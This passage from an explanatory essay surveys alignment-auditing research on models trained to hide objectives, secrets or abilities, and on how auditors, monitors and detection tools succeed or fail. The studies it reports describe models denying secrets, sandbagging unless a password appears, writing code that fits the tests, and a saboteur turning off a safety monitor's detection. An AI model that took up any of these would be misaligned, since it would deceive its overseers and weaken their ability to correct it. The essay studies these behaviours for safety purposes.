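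More time with black-box access might not have been enough. Marks and colleagues had the model continue a third-person text about "the assistant", and 11.4% of samples revealed something about the biases. When they had it write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% did. In the replication, both methods almost always failed once the model had learned to hide its objective.

### The same access, better used

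Auditors can fail even with extensive access to a model, which suggests that lack of information is not the only obstacle. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an AI agent that played the same game. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which translate the model's internal activity into readable form. It found the hidden objective in only 13% of attempts, often because it settled on an early hypothesis and did not abandon it.

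The researchers then ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The agents had the same kinds of access as before, so the extra 29 percentage points came from better reasoning.

Combining the findings is hard too. If ten independent agents each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 75% of the time, but someone would still have to pick out the right finding from up to nine wrong ones. Anthropic used this game to develop the agent, so it may score lower on an unfamiliar model. The agents also sometimes lost track during long investigations in ways that people would not, so they are an imperfect guide to what limits human auditors.

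### Secrets that a smaller model can extract

Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of model to use a secret but deny knowing it. The auditors were always smaller than the models they audited, as a future overseer might be.

| Secret | How the model uses it | Auditor's task |
|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | Gives hints about the word | Name the word in one guess |
| An instruction in the prompt, written in Base64 (a standard text encoding) | Follows it, for example by replying in Polish | Describe the instruction in five guesses |
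| The user's gender | Gives advice suited to that gender | Choose between male and female |

The most effective method was to write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. A related method had the model write the user's next message. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender when the auditor asked about the secret directly. Giving the auditor readings from inside the model helped less, but still worked better than showing the auditor only the conversation. The same readings from a model without the secret generally did not help, so the useful readings contained information about the secret.

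Almost no technique recovered the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly. A model can refuse such a question without using the word, so the word may not show up in its internal activity. An auditor who has the weights may therefore still miss information the model has learned unless the auditor gets the model to use it.

The encoded instruction differs from the other secrets because it is in the prompt, where anyone who can decode Base64 can read it. Cywiński and colleagues chose an auditor, Llama 3.1 8B, that could not decode it, since a better one would have found the answer easily. The target had a reasoning advantage, or at least a skill the auditor lacked. The secret word and the gender gave the target an information advantage, although an auditor could sometimes infer them from the target's hints or advice.

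The small auditors also struggled with large amounts of evidence, such as 200 descriptions of internal features, so the researchers split the auditor's work into stages for the instruction and the gender.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

*AuditBench*, the standing collection of models with planted behaviours, allows a much broader comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. The table shows some of the results.

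| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Ways to make the model continue a text, write the user's message or complete a given opening (one at a time) | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three methods, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Results from another auditing program's test conversations | 30.9% |
| Answers from the model after adjusting its internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

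The second and third rows differ only in who wrote the prompts. Without the helper, the agent never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. With the helper, text continuation led to success 58.0% of the time, about 23 percentage points more. The helper also collected far more output from the model. But the agent could have collected that output itself, so this counts as better reasoning under the rule that evidence is not missing if it was available but unread.

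Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

The tools still made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical about regulating AI, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. With ordinary chat, the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into features that people can often label, it succeeded in 8. The tool showed features related to AI regulation and criticism of government, so the agent knew what to ask about.

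The same tool failed on a model that cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code to fit the tests. The tool showed features related to the input and output of competition problems, a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. In another case, the test conversations plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

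Extra evidence could also distract the agent. When it had the results from the other auditing program, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of the runs where it used those results, it spent its questions on ideas taken from them. Adjusting the model towards honesty often made the model admit to faults it did not have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

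Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easier to check a hypothesis about a model than to think of the right one. An auditor can test a suspicion that the model favours one country's interests with a few questions, but may never ask them without that suspicion. This can be a problem even if the model reasons no better than the auditor, because the model already has the property that the auditor has to guess.

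Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Across all the tools, the average success rate was highest, at 51.3%, for models that had learned their behaviours from documents describing them. It was lowest, at 22.2%, for models that had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that tools that help find planted behaviours may not help as much with behaviours that arise naturally. Narrow training may leave clearer traces inside a model than ordinary training does, so the success rates in these games could overstate how well the tools would work on natural behaviours.

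### When the hidden thing is an ability

A model can also hide what it can do by sandbagging, which means performing below its true ability on a test. This could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game with five models. The red team had trained two, Cedar and Oak, to underperform unless the input contained a password. The other three were benign, although two had odd habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious. The blue team had to identify the sandbaggers without accusing the benign models.

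In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models, and it got two right. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average.

Cedar imitated a weaker model. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, it answered 8 instead of 11, a mistake a small model might easily make. After the first phase, the blue team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team also gave a 95% chance that Yew, a benign model, was sandbagging. Yew was a copy of the trusted model the team was using for comparison, padded with layers that did nothing. The team expected Yew to be more capable than the trusted model and became suspicious when it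 was not. The team's stated probabilities are probably exaggerated, because the rules required high confidence to win.

The blue team failed partly because it had trouble interpreting the evidence it had. Probes of the models' internal activity correctly indicated deception in Cedar across many tasks. But harmless habits such as double negatives set off the probes in other models, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The team rightly suspected Oak of sandbagging in the first phase, but thought it less likely after training Oak on two tasks and seeing no improvement on a third. Oak was sandbagging only on that third task, a set of computer security puzzles, and the team had no time to train it on those puzzles directly.

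The password gave the red team an information advantage, much like the key to an undetectable backdoor. If the blue team had had it, they could have run each test with and without it and compared the scores. It is less clear whether the models had any representation of why they behaved as they did. Taylor and colleagues suggest that training a model to imitate a weaker one may create a reflex without any understanding of the reason for it. An auditor looking for a representation of the aim "hide my ability" might then find none.

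An ability is also harder to confirm than a fact. If a model reveals a secret word, the auditor can check whether it fits the hints. A good test score is equally reliable evidence of ability, as Bergemann and colleagues point out, but a bad one can come from either sandbagging or a lack of ability, and the auditor may not be able to tell which from the transcripts.

Training provided better evidence than reading did. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration of a task could bring out a sandbagger's full ability on that task. In an experiment after the game, training raised Oak's accuracy on the security puzzles by about 35 percentage points. However, the same training improved a benign model by 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so an improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that developers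 may find it easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. A developer who only needs to know how dangerous a model is may not need to know why it was underperforming.

The demonstrations came from a stronger model. If a model is better at a task than anyone else, there may be nobody to demonstrate it. A developer could instead reward the model for good attempts, but someone would have to recognise a good attempt, and a sandbagging model might make too few of them to reward. The auditor then faces a model that has a reasoning advantage as well as a hidden ability. A model could also perform well when it detects that it is in training and underperform elsewhere. The sandbagging models in the study followed a fixed trigger, so they may have been easier to correct than a model that decides for itself when to underperform.

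### Evidence lost in a summary

Auditors can miss a model that makes no effort to hide. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it from auditors, and included two benign models. In one test, a saboteur had to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, and it stopped the crashes by turning off the monitor's detection of misbehaviour.

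An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations and a report on each model. A human researcher then had two hours to judge all five models, and got every one right. But the automated auditor's reports and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs.

The automated auditor already had the evidence it needed against the other two. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, sometimes with written statements that the model intended it. But it left these examples out of its overall report, and they were hard to detect in the averages, which also included many less serious oddities. The human found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. The automated auditor failed to give a few decisive examples more weight than thousands of ordinary ones.

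The saboteurs were open about what they were doing, which made this case easy in one way. But it was also unusually hard, because the benign models, like the saboteurs, behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. Comparing the saboteurs' averages with a released model's would have been enough to expose all three.

### Audits in which everything is visible

Some audits give the reviewer all the material from the start. *Auditing Sabotage Bench* (2026) is a test built from nine existing pieces of AI safety research. Reviewers see a complete research codebase and have to tell whether it is the real one or a subtly sabotaged version, which people do poorly.

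Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark to test oversight methods in a November research note, *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*. An AI judge did little or no better with debate than when it reviewed the codebase alone. A second method did somewhat better. It ran many agents in parallel, each investigating one narrow way the research might have been sabotaged.

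The researchers measured the results by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a judge scores every codebase by how suspicious it seems, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen sabotaged codebase scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. The parallel searches raised AUROC by about 0.09, so the judge would put about nine more of every 100 such pairs in the right order. But Yudelson and colleagues say this gain is within noise, so the method may not be better.

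The reviewers have the whole codebase, so their main difficulty is reasoning about it, including finding the time to examine everything. The saboteur has one extra piece of information, a record of what it changed. A reviewer with the original code could compare the two versions and find the change almost immediately. As with the secret primes, either the missing record or enough analysis would remove the saboteur's advantage. Real research usually has no unsabotaged version to compare with, so the reviewer has to rely on analysis.

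That analysis is improving quickly for ordinary errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well AI models find errors in research papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models, some 18 months earlier, found about 30% of the known errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% of the errors in papers that had only one. The price of finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

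This comes close to measuring reasoning directly, because the models improved while access to the full papers stayed the same. But newer models may also know more about statistics and research methods, so some of the gain could come from learned facts. The 99% figure leaves out false alarms, which the study measures separately and with a different model. The errors also come from a fixed list of types, and a saboteur could choose a type outside that list. High recall on this test doesn't mean the same model would catch deliberate sabotage.

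### Access to a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. An auditor who can read that reasoning has evidence about why the model acted as it did, which the answer alone may not reveal. In the audit of the saboteurs, for example, one model wrote that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

The auditor still has to find the relevant passage and understand it. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. METR obtained about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). The agents had also left about 1.2 million file fragments on a message board they had set up without permission.

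This was far better access than most outside auditors get, but no team of people could read so much in time. METR had AI systems analyse it, at a cost of about $400,000, and by the end could process 400 million tokens a minute. The access had reduced one information advantage, but the investigators now depended on another group of AIs to interpret the evidence, and had to worry about whether those AIs were describing it correctly.

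Like the accountant with 10,000 pages, they could check a reported finding by reading the passage it came from, but could not easily check a claim that nothing else important had happened.

Interpretability tools have a similar limitation. In the replication of Anthropic's game, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited a bias, for instance when it recommended a film. The feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects in the original model. The researchers could see the connection because they knew about the hidden objective, but they were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not know what to look for.

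Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Auditors would then have to rely more on a model's internal activity, which is harder to interpret than a written statement of intent. Auditors in the sandbagging game already faced this problem, because the red team had trained Cedar to underperform without having to reason about it in writing.
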